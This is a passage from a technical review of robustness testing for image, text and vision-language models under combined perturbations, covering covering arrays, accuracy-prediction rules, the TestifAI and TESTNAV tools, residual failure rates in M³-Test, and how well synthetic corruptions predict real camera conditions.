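The guarantee is weaker for image models because a third change can hide a failure. Suppose a model misreads a sign when the picture is dark and blurred, but reads it correctly if the program also increases the contrast. The array tests each combination of darkness and blur at only one contrast level, and the model may read the sign correctly at that level. The cause of a failure can also be hard to identify because the array never tests a change on its own. Of the 36 conditions above, 20 have three active changes, 15 have two and one has none.

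Anyone claiming "100% coverage" therefore needs to say what is being counted. The array covers 100% of pairs but only 17% of conditions. Running the original and all 15 single changes covers 33 of the 108 pairs, or 31%, because "no change" counts as a setting. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to calculate such figures for any set of tests, even one not designed as an array.

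The unit varies even more in work on neural networks. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one tool that covers combinations of neurons, another that covers combinations of labels, and a third that covers regions of a generator's codes. None of these tools measures the share of lighting and noise conditions tested. Covering every pair also doesn't guarantee finding failures efficiently. In Wan and Wang's tests, pairwise arrays found fewer vulnerable questions than trying the strongest combinations first.

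### Multiplying the accuracies of single changes

The easiest way to predict a model's accuracy under a combination of perturbations is to multiply its accuracies under each one alone. For example, if three perturbations act independently and the model's accuracies under them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, Arif and colleagues expect an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for the combination.

This calculation counts errors on the original inputs three times. The study's driving model is right on 82.2% of unaltered pictures. If three perturbations had no effect, its accuracy would still be 82.2%, but the product rule would give 0.822³, or 55.5%.

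To fix this, the tester can divide each accuracy by the accuracy on unaltered inputs, A, which gives the robustness score defined in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). Multiplying the scores and then multiplying once by A gives

predicted accuracy = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ / A²,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the accuracies under the single changes. If A is 0.95, the prediction in the example rises from 0.504 to 0.56.

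Wan and Wang's averages allow a check of this correction. The predictions below use each model's average accuracy under single changes for both the image change and the text change:

| Model | Original inputs | Single changes | Plain product | Corrected product | Measured for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 16.0% | 38.7% | 38.6% |
| LLaVA | 69.1% | 67.9% | 46.1% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
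| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.5% | 69.4% | 48.1% | 67.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6% | 74.3% | 55.2% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

The plain product is far too low, and the corrected one is almost exact. But this is an easy test because the average single change lowers these models' accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Subtracting the two losses from the original accuracy works just as well. The averages also cover 400 combinations, so they don't show how well either rule predicts the result for a particular combination.

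Even the corrected rule assumes that failures under different changes are unrelated. Suppose a model gets all 100 original images right, and three changes, applied separately, make it fail on 10, 20 and 30 of them. If the smaller groups of failures lie within the largest, the model could still get 70 images right when all three changes are applied together. If the groups don't overlap, it gets at most 40 right, unless one change undoes the harm of another. The product rule predicts about 50 in both cases.

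Overlap is plausible because some inputs are harder than others. For example, a model may misread the same small, faded sign under blur, noise and darkness. Wan and Wang found that failures under combinations also clustered on the same questions. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly under each change alone, it failed 21.9% under at least two combinations. If failures had been scattered at random but produced the same number of vulnerable questions, the figure would have been 4.6%.

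Two changes can also cause a failure together when neither does alone. Suppose the right answer leads the nearest wrong one by 1.0 point, blur reduces this lead by 0.6 and noise reduces it by 0.7. The model passes both single tests, but together the two changes put the wrong answer 0.3 points ahead. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) searched for such failures in models that process images and text. They ran the original, the changed image, the changed text and the combination, and checked that only the combination failed. Among models that provide scores, adding the two separate effects on the scores predicted all but 16.5% of these failures, as in the example. Accuracy figures don't record how close the model came to failing on each input, so they can't show in advance that the effects will add up to a failure.

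### Checking for independence

Arif and colleagues propose testing whether changes act independently before relying on multiplication. The tester runs all the pairs, compares each measured accuracy with its predicted value, and adds up the squared differences, scaled by the expected sampling error:

χ² = sum of (measured − predicted)² / [predicted × (1 − predicted) / N],

where N is the number of inputs. A large total is evidence against independence.

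The result depends heavily on N. If the rule predicts 0.72 and the tester measures 0.74, the difference is about 0.4 standard errors with 100 inputs but about 4.5 with 10,000. A small test can therefore miss real dependence, while a large one will reject predictions that are accurate enough for practical use. The formula also treats the predicted value as exact, although the tester calculates it from measured accuracies. Nor does the formula account for the same inputs appearing in every condition.

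Changes that are independent in pairs may still be dependent when all three are combined. For example, suppose a test set consists of four equal groups of images, W, X, Y and Z. Darkening makes the model fail on W and X, blur on W and Y, and noise on W and Z. The model still succeeds on half of the images under each change and on a quarter under each pair, as multiplication predicts. Under all three changes it succeeds on none, although multiplication predicts one eighth. Arif and colleagues consider three-way independence likely when all the pairs are independent, but only testing all three changes together can confirm it.

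### How TestifAI makes its predictions

TestifAI, which Arif and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, doesn't require the changes to be independent. It learns from measured pairs how the changes combine. They call the approach partial model tomography, by analogy with a medical scan that reconstructs a body from a limited set of projections. For three families, it works as follows:

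1. The tester chooses the families and severity levels.
2. The program runs the original condition, the 15 single changes and the 75 pairs, 91 conditions in all. It stops each run early if the accuracy settles.
3. It trains a predictor on the results and estimates the accuracy under the 125 triples.
4. The tester asks for the average accuracy over any region of the library.

To decide when to stop early, the program divides the test set into batches of 100 inputs and compares the accuracy of successive batches. It stops when three successive differences are all below 0.005. Accuracy on 100 inputs moves in steps of 0.01, so the published algorithm stops early only if four batches in a row have exactly the same accuracy. Four given batches agree about once in 4,000 times when the true accuracy is 50%, and about two times in three when it is 99.9%. The rule therefore saves work mainly when the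 model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong.

The predictor is a random forest, which averages the estimates of 100 decision trees. Each tree splits the results using questions such as "Is blur above level 2?" until it reaches a group of similar conditions, and its estimate is the share of right answers in that group. The forest can't estimate worst-case robustness because it receives only the severity levels and whether each answer was right, not which picture each answer was for.

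A random forest normally gives each tree a different sample of the data and a limited choice of questions. Arif and colleagues turned off both features. Their trees can therefore differ only when two questions divide the data equally well, which makes the forest close to a single tree.

Trees also have trouble predicting beyond the conditions in their training data. For blur 4, brightness 4 and contrast 4, a tree might return the accuracy of the most similar measured condition, such as blur 4 and brightness 4 with no contrast change. If the contrast change lowers accuracy further, this estimate is too high. No estimate can fall below the lowest accuracy in the training results, even if some triples are much worse than every pair.

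Arif and colleagues compared the forest with three other kinds of learned model in preliminary experiments. A simple formula would have been another useful comparison. If there are no interactions beyond pairs, the accuracy under changes 1, 2 and 3 is approximately

r₁₂ × r₁₃ × r₂₃ × A / (r₁ × r₂ × r₃),

where r₁₂ is the accuracy under changes 1 and 2 together. Unlike a tree, this formula can predict an accuracy lower than any measured so far.

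### Savings compared with the full grid

Arif and colleagues tested TestifAI on five tasks, four with images and one with text. They also ran all 216 conditions on each task to check the predictions. This full grid is the baseline for the savings:

| Task | Model | Three families | Accuracy on original inputs | Model runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 98.4% | 72.7% |
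| CIFAR-10 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 94.7% | 61.6% |
| Objects in driving pictures | YOLOv11 | Shift, scale, contrast | 82.2% | 73.15% |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | Darkening, video coding errors, Gaussian blur | 97.6% | 83% |
| Pairs of questions with the same meaning or not | RoBERTa | Synonyms, typing errors, contractions | 91.2% | 58% |

Leaving out the triples saves 58% of the runs on every task, because 125 of the 216 runs are triples. This part of the saving would be the same for a poor predictor. Arif and colleagues obtained the rest through early stopping, which removed well over half of the remaining runs for traffic signs, less than a tenth for the CIFAR-10 photographs and none for the question pairs.

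The full grid is a baseline that takes many runs because it tests every input under every condition. For the digits, it takes 2.16 million runs, compared with about 600,000 for TestifAI. A tester could instead run all 216 conditions on a random 1,000 of the 10,000 digits. This would take only 216,000 runs and, without any prediction, would measure the accuracy under each condition to within about three percentage points with 95% confidence.

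Prediction becomes more attractive as the library grows. With four families, only 171 of the 1,296 conditions have at most two changes, so running only those saves 87% of the runs even without early stopping. But if the tester needs only one average over the whole library, 10,000 random pairs of input and condition are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. TestifAI is more useful when people will later ask about many regions not specified in advance.

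### Accuracy over regions of the library

A question to TestifAI can combine several limits. For example, "zoom above level 2, or brightness at level 5 with blur at level 1" selects 111 of the 216 conditions. The answer is the average of their measured or predicted accuracies, with each condition weighted equally however often it occurs in use.

Arif and colleagues tested twelve such questions. The amount of prediction differed greatly between them:

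| Region | Conditions | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three levels at most 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| All three levels at most 2 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| All three levels at most 4 | 125 | 61 | 64 |
| The whole library | 216 | 91 | 125 |
| All three levels at least 3 | 27 | 0 | 27 |

The error is the predicted accuracy minus the true accuracy, so a positive error means TestifAI overestimates the model's accuracy. The paper's summary gives an aggregate error of less than 7%. However, in the region where all three levels are at least 3, the error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task. This region contains only triples the predictor had never seen, so its error is a better test of prediction than the aggregate. It also contains the most severe combinations, which may matter most to an engineer.

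Averages over larger regions look more accurate because they include measured conditions. If the measured conditions have no error and the predicted ones are on average 10 points too high, the average for the whole library is only 5.8 points too high.

The figures for single conditions are diluted in the same way, because the program had measured 91 of the 216 conditions. More than 90% of the errors across all 216 were between −0.1 and 0.1, but if all the larger errors fell among the 125 triples, up to 17% of the triples could have been off by more than 10 points. Prediction worked best for the CIFAR-10 photographs and the question pairs, where every error was within 5 points. Errors were larger and more variable for the digits and traffic signs.

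The choice of settings may also have favoured TestifAI. Arif and colleagues selected the forest's settings by their accuracy on a set of measured triples. A tester who wants to avoid running triples wouldn't have those results.

Good evidence supports starting with the simple conditions. When Arif and colleagues instead trained the forest on the same number of conditions chosen at random from the whole library, its predictions were consistently worse. The forest trained on singles and pairs was about as accurate with four families as with three, and adding some triples made it more accurate. Arif and colleagues recommend running a few triples whenever larger interactions seem likely.

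### TESTNAV and the search for realistic failures

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches the same kind of library for conditions that greatly reduce the model's accuracy while changing the inputs as little as possible. The tool doesn't estimate results for conditions it hasn't run.

The two goals conflict, since stronger changes usually lower accuracy more. Suppose condition A lowers accuracy by 30 points with a similarity to the original of 0.9, B lowers it by 50 points with a similarity of 0.6, and C lowers it by 25 points with a similarity of 0.8. A is better than C on both counts, so C drops out. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so both remain. The conditions that remain after all comparisons form the Pareto front, and TESTNAV tries to find all of them.

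It uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II:

1. It runs 110 conditions chosen at random and records the loss of accuracy and the similarity for each.
2. It creates new conditions by mixing the severity levels of existing ones and changing some at random.
3. It runs the new conditions and ranks them together with the old ones, placing those that no other condition beats on both goals at the top.
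4. It keeps the best 110, preferring conditions that differ from the others in their balance of damage and similarity, and returns to step 2.

The experiments covered small photographs (Tiny-ImageNet), question pairs, and two collections of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). Each dataset had four perturbation families with six severity levels per family, which gives 1,296 conditions. Arif and colleagues ran all of them to find the true front and compared TESTNAV with three other methods. Random search tries conditions in random order. Greedy search changes one severity level at a time and moves to the best neighbour. A genetic algorithm mixes conditions as TESTNAV does, but uses the lower of the two goals' scores as its single score.

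The scores below are the average share of the front that each method had found as the number of tested conditions rose from 1 to 1,296. A random order should score about 0.5.

| Task and measure of similarity | Conditions on the front | TESTNAV | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 27 | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Photographs, KID | 27 | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
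| Question pairs, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Question pairs, BERTScore | 12 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERTScore | 17 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERTScore | 30 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and chrF compares the short character sequences in two texts.

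TESTNAV clearly beats random search but leads in only three of the eight comparisons. Arif and colleagues say it works best when the front is broad. The results on photographs fit this, but greedy search won the comparison with the largest front, which had 30 conditions. Simple greedy search is therefore worth trying first on text and code.

TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times as fast as the other search methods that found all of it. It had to run between 35.8% and 89.3% of the conditions to do this, or about 460 to 1,160. Running conditions in random order would take about 1,200 to 1,250 on average for fronts of these sizes, so the saving at the upper end is small. A tester with a new library also wouldn't know when the front was complete.

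TESTNAV had a tuning advantage in the comparison. Arif and colleagues chose its settings from 64 combinations, based on how well each recovered the true fronts on the same four tasks. They ran the genetic algorithm with those settings too, although others might have suited it better.

Searching only for damage worked badly, scoring between 0.185 and 0.384, while searching only for similarity scored between 0.612 and 0.771. The top of that second range is higher than any of TESTNAV's scores, so searching only for similarity worked better in at least one comparison. One likely reason is that the front includes very mild conditions that cause little damage. A condition on the front therefore isn't necessarily a serious problem, and the tester still has to look at the loss of accuracy.

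The measure of similarity also affects which conditions count as realistic. For the photographs, 21 of the 27 conditions on the front had one or two active changes when the researchers used SSIM, but only 11 did when they used KID. The choice of measure could therefore change an engineer's conclusions about how much large combinations matter, even with the same model and pictures.

### Searching for failures or predicting averages

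TestifAI suits questions about typical performance, such as whether accuracy stays above 80% on average in moderate blur and noise. It can easily miss a single bad triple, because its estimates come from simpler conditions that the model may handle well. TESTNAV can find that triple by running it, and the engineer can then inspect the failures or add similar pictures to the training data. But, as with any search, the average accuracy over the conditions it has run is a poor estimate of the average over the whole library.

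A tester can correct a predicted average with a modest number of extra runs. Suppose TestifAI predicts an average accuracy of 62% for the 125 triples. The tester draws 20 of them at random, runs each on the full test set and finds that their true accuracies average 5 points lower than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 57%. If the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error is about 2 points. The 20 triples must come from a random draw, not from a TESTNAV search.

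## What a passed test leaves unexamined

A model can pass when each change is applied alone and still fail when changes are combined. The most direct way to count these failures is to run the complete library at least once.

Wan and Wang did this in their preprint *M³-Test*, with four vision-language models and 1,500 questions about pictures from three public collections. Their library alters the picture through blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness or contrast. It alters the text through typing errors, neighbouring-key substitutions, misread characters, spacing and punctuation, or capital letters. Each of these ten families has four levels, which gives 40 single changes and 400 joint conditions.

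### Replaying a reduced test on saved results

Once the full results exist, a tester can measure what any smaller test would have missed:

1. Run the model on every input under every condition, and save each result.
2. Keep the inputs that pass the starting tests, which in *M³-Test* are the original and the 40 single changes.
3. Look up the results for the conditions in the reduced test, and accept the inputs that pass all of them.
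4. Count the accepted inputs that fail under any other condition.

The replay needs no further model runs, so the tester can compare many reduced tests. The altered inputs have to stay the same throughout. Wan and Wang's joint tests reuse the exact blurred picture and misspelled question from the single tests, so a new random edit can't cause a joint failure.

Suppose that N inputs pass the starting tests, F of them fail somewhere in the full library, and the reduced test catches D of those F. Then

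discovery = D / F

residual failure = (F − D) / (N − D).

For Qwen2.5-VL, 540 questions passed the starting tests and 155 of them failed some combination. The 25 strongest combinations, with both changes at level 4, caught 92. Discovery was therefore 92 / 155, or 59%, and residual failure was 63 / 448, or 14.1%. The table also shows a larger reduced test, the 100 combinations in which both changes have the same level:

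| Model | Passed the starting tests | Failed some combination | Residual failure after the 25 strongest | Residual failure after 100 equal-level combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 89 (61.4%) | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 117 (21.3%) | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 155 (28.7%) | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 170 (25.8%) | 11.4% | 7.0% |

Discovery is useful for comparing tests, but an engineer deciding whether to trust a pass needs to know the residual failure. The 100 equal-level combinations found 73% of BLIP-2's affected questions but still left a residual failure of 30%, because so many of its questions were affected.

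### How few failures can affect many questions

The Qwen models failed less than 0.6% of their joint tests, but 26–29% of the questions were affected, because each question was tested many times and a single failure was enough to count it. Qwen2.5-VL took 400 joint tests on each of 540 questions, or 216,000 in total, and failed 1,111 of them (0.51%). Those failures were spread across 155 questions (28.7%), an average of about seven each.

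The same 1,111 failures could have affected far fewer questions, or far more. They would have affected only three questions (0.6%) if they had been concentrated in as few as possible, and about 87% if they had been distributed at random.

Worst-case robustness over all 1,500 questions is lower still, because it also includes the questions on which the models failed the starting tests. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions (25.7%) correctly under all 441 conditions, and Qwen3-VL answered 488 (32.5%). Both percentages are less than half of the models' average accuracies on the joint conditions.

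All of these shares depend on the library. When Wan and Wang kept only three image and three text families (144 joint conditions), the share of affected questions fell to an average of 16.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15.1% for Qwen3-VL, and it varied considerably with the choice of families. The share was far higher in *VLTest*, where Duan and colleagues ran up to 1,000 joint tests per input on smaller models, using rewritten sentences and edited picture content. They found at least one confirmed joint failure on 98% of the inputs.

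### Failures that the strongest combinations miss

On one question, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" for the original, all 40 single changes and all 25 of the strongest combinations. But it answered "brown" when the mildest blur was combined with level 2 of the misread characters. It also failed on three other combinations of blur and misread characters, for a total of 4 failures in the 400 joint conditions.

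A random choice of 25 conditions would probably have missed them too. The chance that all four lie among the 375 conditions left out is

(375 / 400) × (374 / 399) × (373 / 398) × (372 / 397) ≈ 0.77,

so 25 random tests find a failure only about 23% of the time. A 95% chance requires 211 tests, more than half of the joint conditions. In general, if h of n conditions fail, the chance that B random tests find at least one is 1 − C(n − h, B) / C(n, B).

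Testing only the highest levels can miss failures at lower ones, because the program draws the text edits for each level separately, as it does with this library's brightness changes. Level 4 of the typing errors alters more words on average than level 3, but it may leave the one word that matters unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL passed the strongest combinations on 63 of the affected questions, but it failed more than half of those 63 with the picture at level 4 and the text at level 3. The picture is the same in the strongest combination, so the difference must come from the text.

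This makes the 11–14% harder to interpret. The library contains only one version of each change at each level, and a second set of random edits at level 4 might have caught many of the questions the first set missed. The figure therefore combines failures from untested levels with failures from untested random draws. To separate them, a tester could run several versions of the strongest combinations and count how many of the missed questions fail.

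### Checking whether the failures are real

A single wrong answer in 400 makes a question count as affected, so even rare false failures could distort the result. If 0.1% of joint tests failed by accident, independently, about 33% of perfectly robust questions would appear affected.

Wan and Wang therefore ran every joint failure of the two Qwen models again, together with an equal number of passed tests from the same questions:

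| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that failed again | 998 of 1,111 (89.8%) | 993 of 1,098 (90.4%) |
| Passed tests that now failed | 3 of 1,111 (0.3%) | 7 of 1,098 (0.6%) |
| Affected questions with at least one repeated failure | 151 of 155 | 161 of 170 |

If the original failures had been due to chance, those tests should have failed again about as rarely as the tests that were passed the first time. A stricter count includes only failures that recurred when the original question and both versions with a single change were again answered correctly. By that count, 148 and 157 questions are still affected, or 27.4% and 23.9% of those that passed the starting tests. The residual failure rate after the strongest combinations falls slightly, to 13.2% and 9.4%.

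However, Wan and Wang repeated all of the failures and only a small sample of the passes, so the number of affected questions could only go down. A second run of the whole library would also turn some passes into failures, possibly on questions that had no failures before.

Some of the failures may not have recurred because the second run processed one request at a time, whereas the first processed four or six. Although both runs always chose the most probable next piece of text, which should rule out randomness, *MarginGate* (2026) reports that small numerical differences can make the same request produce different text alone and in a larger batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using 32-bit numbers almost eliminated such variation across graphics cards and batch sizes, whereas a common 16-bit format left a substantial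 amount. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of the inputs should therefore keep the batch size and hardware fixed.

Grading is another possible source of false failures. The program accepts exact matches with a reference answer and passes the rest to an automated judge, itself a small Qwen model. The judge checks whether the answer is correct and whether it is short and direct, as the instruction requires. Grading on correctness alone changes residual failure only slightly, to 15.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL.

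Wan and Wang also reviewed 71 failures by hand, all from questions with exactly one failed combination, where a single grading error would change the outcome. They upheld 57 (80%). Of the other 14, four were answers the judge should have accepted, four had problems with the input or its eligibility, and six remained in dispute. Even if the failure were a mistake in every question with only one, more than a fifth of each model's questions would still have failures.

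That lower limit is less certain than it looks. The judge always assigns the same grade to identical answers to a question, so one wrong grade can produce several failures on that question. The review left out questions with several failures, and an independent check of a random sample of those questions would be more convincing.

### Choosing tests from earlier models' results

If different models tend to fail under the same combinations, a tester can use old results to decide what to run first on a new model. Wan and Wang counted how often each of the 400 joint conditions had caused a failure in the other three models, then tested the target model starting with the conditions that had caused the most failures. They set the order using four fifths of the images and measured failure discovery on the rest.

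The table shows the share of affected questions that each order found within 25 joint tests per question. The program skipped duplicate inputs, so the strongest-first order found somewhat more of these questions than the fixed set of 25 strongest combinations.

| Order of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |
| Learned from the same model on other images | 81% | 81% |
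| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Random | 43% | 44% |

Testing the strongest combinations first found more affected questions than even the best of the 64 covering arrays. With the order learned from other models, 25 tests left a residual failure of 7.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.5% for Qwen3-VL, slightly less than the 100 equal-level combinations left.

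The learned order's advantage over strongest-first is largest when very few tests are run. After ten joint tests, the learned order had found about 70% of the affected questions and strongest-first about 30%. Part of that gap may come from how strongest-first breaks ties. The 25 strongest combinations are equally strong, so the program takes them in order of their names, and the first ten may leave out whole families.

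Each Qwen model has a close relative among the other three, which may make the transfer look better than it would for an unrelated model. LLaVA-1.5 has no relative in the group and still gained 11 percentage points over strongest-first. BLIP-2 gained five points, but with only 89 affected questions, that difference could be due to chance.

The models overlap more clearly in the combinations they handle badly than in the individual inputs they handle badly. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) compared five open models on which questions kept the same answer after small changes to the image. The correlation between any two models ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 1 means complete agreement. An old model's results are therefore a better guide to which conditions to test than to which questions will fail.

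Producing the old results from scratch takes far more runs than the testing itself. Testing a Qwen model on about 300 questions with the learned order took 12,400 to 12,900 runs, most of them for the starting tests. Collecting old results from the other three models took another 327,000 to 349,000 runs. Collecting them from the same model took fewer, between 132,000 and 154,000.

Those last figures cover about 1,200 questions, which implies that the complete library needs roughly 33,000 to 38,000 runs for 300 questions if the tester applies the joint conditions only to questions that pass the starting tests. The complete library would also find all the affected questions instead of 80%. A tester who had to generate the three-model history would need to reuse it in about 13 to 17 tests of this size before it saved any runs. The method is mainly worthwhile for organisations that already have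 full results from earlier models.

Full results can also show what changes when one model replaces another. Of the 385 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly under every condition, Qwen3-VL did the same for 307. It failed 10 of the other 78 on the original input, 32 under a single change and 36 only under a combination, so an engineer who tested only single changes would have missed nearly half of the losses. Qwen3-VL is still better overall, because it answered correctly under every condition 181 questions that the older model had failed under at least one.

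### Evidence from larger models

All four models in *M³-Test* are open and have at most 8 billion parameters. No published audit of a larger model appears to include both a complete joint library and a measured residual failure. Several studies of larger models provide part of the evidence.

Duan and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on three tasks. The 32-billion-parameter version had 20–29% fewer confirmed joint failures than the 8-billion-parameter one, but it still had 112 to 176 per 1,000 joint tests. Two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 122 to 194 per 1,000, based on only 38 to 45 starting inputs per task. Greater size seems to reduce joint failures without eliminating them. The comparison between models is inexact because each model's tests started from the inputs that model had answered correctly. These rates can't be compared with the 0.5% in *M³-Test*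 because the edits are so different.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap in two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers on average, but 19% of the images had at least one changed answer. For Gemini, the figures were 7% and 17%. The changed answers include corrections as well as new mistakes. The researchers did not combine image changes with text changes on these models.

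In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) searched for failures in four open models with up to 30 billion parameters. In several of their experiments, changing the picture and text together caused at least as many failures as changing only one of them, with smaller edits to each. People judged the altered inputs understandable in only 60–76% of assessments, so some failures may come from unfair tests.

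*VLM-UQBench* (2026) includes more recent commercial models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but reports results only for individual perturbations, at one strength per family. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) combines damage to text, pictures and sound, and found that the loss of accuracy depended on the model and did not simply grow with the number of damaged channels. Neither paper shows how many inputs would pass each change alone but fail a combination.

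## Whether library results predict performance in use

Even a complete run of a perturbation library tests a model only on altered copies of stored inputs. A model that scores well can still perform poorly in use for three reasons. Real darkness or fog may differ from the simulated versions. The model may encounter changes that the library doesn't include. And the system that uses the model, such as a car, may fail even when the model's individual outputs look acceptable.

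### Photographing the same pictures

The most direct way to check simulated changes is to photograph the same pictures under controlled light. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, set up a dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a computer-controlled camera. They displayed 2,000 pictures of 200 kinds of object and photographed each with the lamps on and off, at dozens of combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO (sensor sensitivity). Their collection, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

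A screen gives off its own light, which hides some of the effect of the lamps. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore photographed 1,000 paper prints under six lighting settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) considers this collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, the more realistic test of surrounding light. The table shows the accuracy of some of the 12 models that they tested, averaged over 27 manual camera settings:

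| Model | Original files | Photographed screen | Photographed prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 with more data and distorted training pictures | 87.0% | 61.4% | 23.6% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 66.3% | 21.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 65.5% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 79.8% | 35.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 90.7% | 65.6% | 21.4% |

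The prints were far harder than the screen photographs, but the models' ranking changed little. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two photographed collections is 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The one large exception was the second ResNet-50, which rose from ninth place to fifth. Accuracy on the original files predicts the ranking on prints less well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. A tester could have used the screen photographs to choose a model for the prints, but not to predict its accuracy on them.

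The averages include badly exposed photographs, some of which lack the features that a model would need to recognise the object. The manual settings vary the exposure time 250-fold, the ISO 64-fold and the light through the aperture about 10-fold, a combined range of about 17 stops. With the camera's automatic exposure, average accuracy was 59.8% on the screen and 34.2% on the prints. The screen figure is lower than the average over the manual settings, so a tester can't assume that automatic exposure will keep accuracy high.

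### Synthetic scores against real conditions

Neither study lists ImageNet-C scores for these 12 models, but Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic and real conditions directly. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. The synthetic test applied the 15 families of ImageNet-C at severity level 3, and the real test used ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlations across models were as follows:

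| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 families | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues draw too broad a conclusion from the first row, that synthetic changes are a reliable proxy and researchers need not collect real ones. A correlation of 0.759 accounts for about 58% of the variation between models (0.759²), and the correlation for fog accounts for only 12%. Synthetic frost predicted results in real fog better than synthetic fog did, which suggests that the correlations partly reflect how good each model is in general. The poor result for night is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness family makes pictures brighter. ACDC also shows different streets from the synthetic test, so the comparison mixes the effects of bad weather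 and a change of place.

Wei and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same pictures throughout. They ran 44 classifiers on 18 synthetic versions of each picture in the two ImageNet-ES test sets. For each model, they took the pictures it classified correctly in the original and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct answer on the synthetic versions. They then checked which pictures the model got wrong when they were photographed.

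Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest by the synthetic results contained 67% of the failures on the screen and 45% of those on prints. These averages imply that a picture in the riskiest fifth was about eight times as likely to fail as any other picture when shown on the screen, and about three times as likely when printed. When pictures were ranked by the model's confidence on the original picture instead, the riskiest 20% contained 58% of the failures on the screen and 36% of those on prints. When each picture was given the synthetic score of another picture of the same kind of object, the ranking was little better than chance, so the synthetic results were informative about individual pictures.

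"Mild" conditions are those in which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy. They include 44 of the 54 screen conditions but only 51 of the 162 print conditions. In the 86 print conditions with average accuracy below 20%, a failing picture ranked as riskier than a passing one only 51% of the time, compared with 80% under mild conditions.

Synthetic results can also help predict a model's overall accuracy, if the tester has other models' results on photographed pictures. Wei and colleagues fitted a formula to some groups of models and applied it to a group they had left out. Under mild conditions, its predictions were off by an average of 2.9 percentage points for the screen and 3.4 for the prints. The formula also uses accuracy on unaltered pictures, so these errors don't show how much the synthetic results contributed.

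Even where a synthetic library predicts real accuracy poorly, it has practical advantages. When ImageNet-ES was photographed, the one-second pauses between camera settings alone took about two days, and a tester who changes the camera would have to start again. A program can produce the altered pictures overnight and change one thing at a time. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) says that real-camera studies often lack common severity scales, so their results are hard to compare. A library is therefore well suited to finding obvious weaknesses early and to comparing two versions of a model on identical inputs. But the tester has to save those inputs or their random seeds. Wei and colleagues did not keep the seeds for their synthetic pictures, so they can't guarantee that anyone could recreate them exactly.

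### Training on the changes in the test

ImageNet-C began as a test of unfamiliar changes. Models at the time were usually trained on ImageNet's unaltered photographs, so a good score on blur or noise meant that a model could handle changes it hadn't seen in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this is no longer true. Many newer models are trained on huge web collections, such as LAION, which already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score may therefore come from training on similar pictures.

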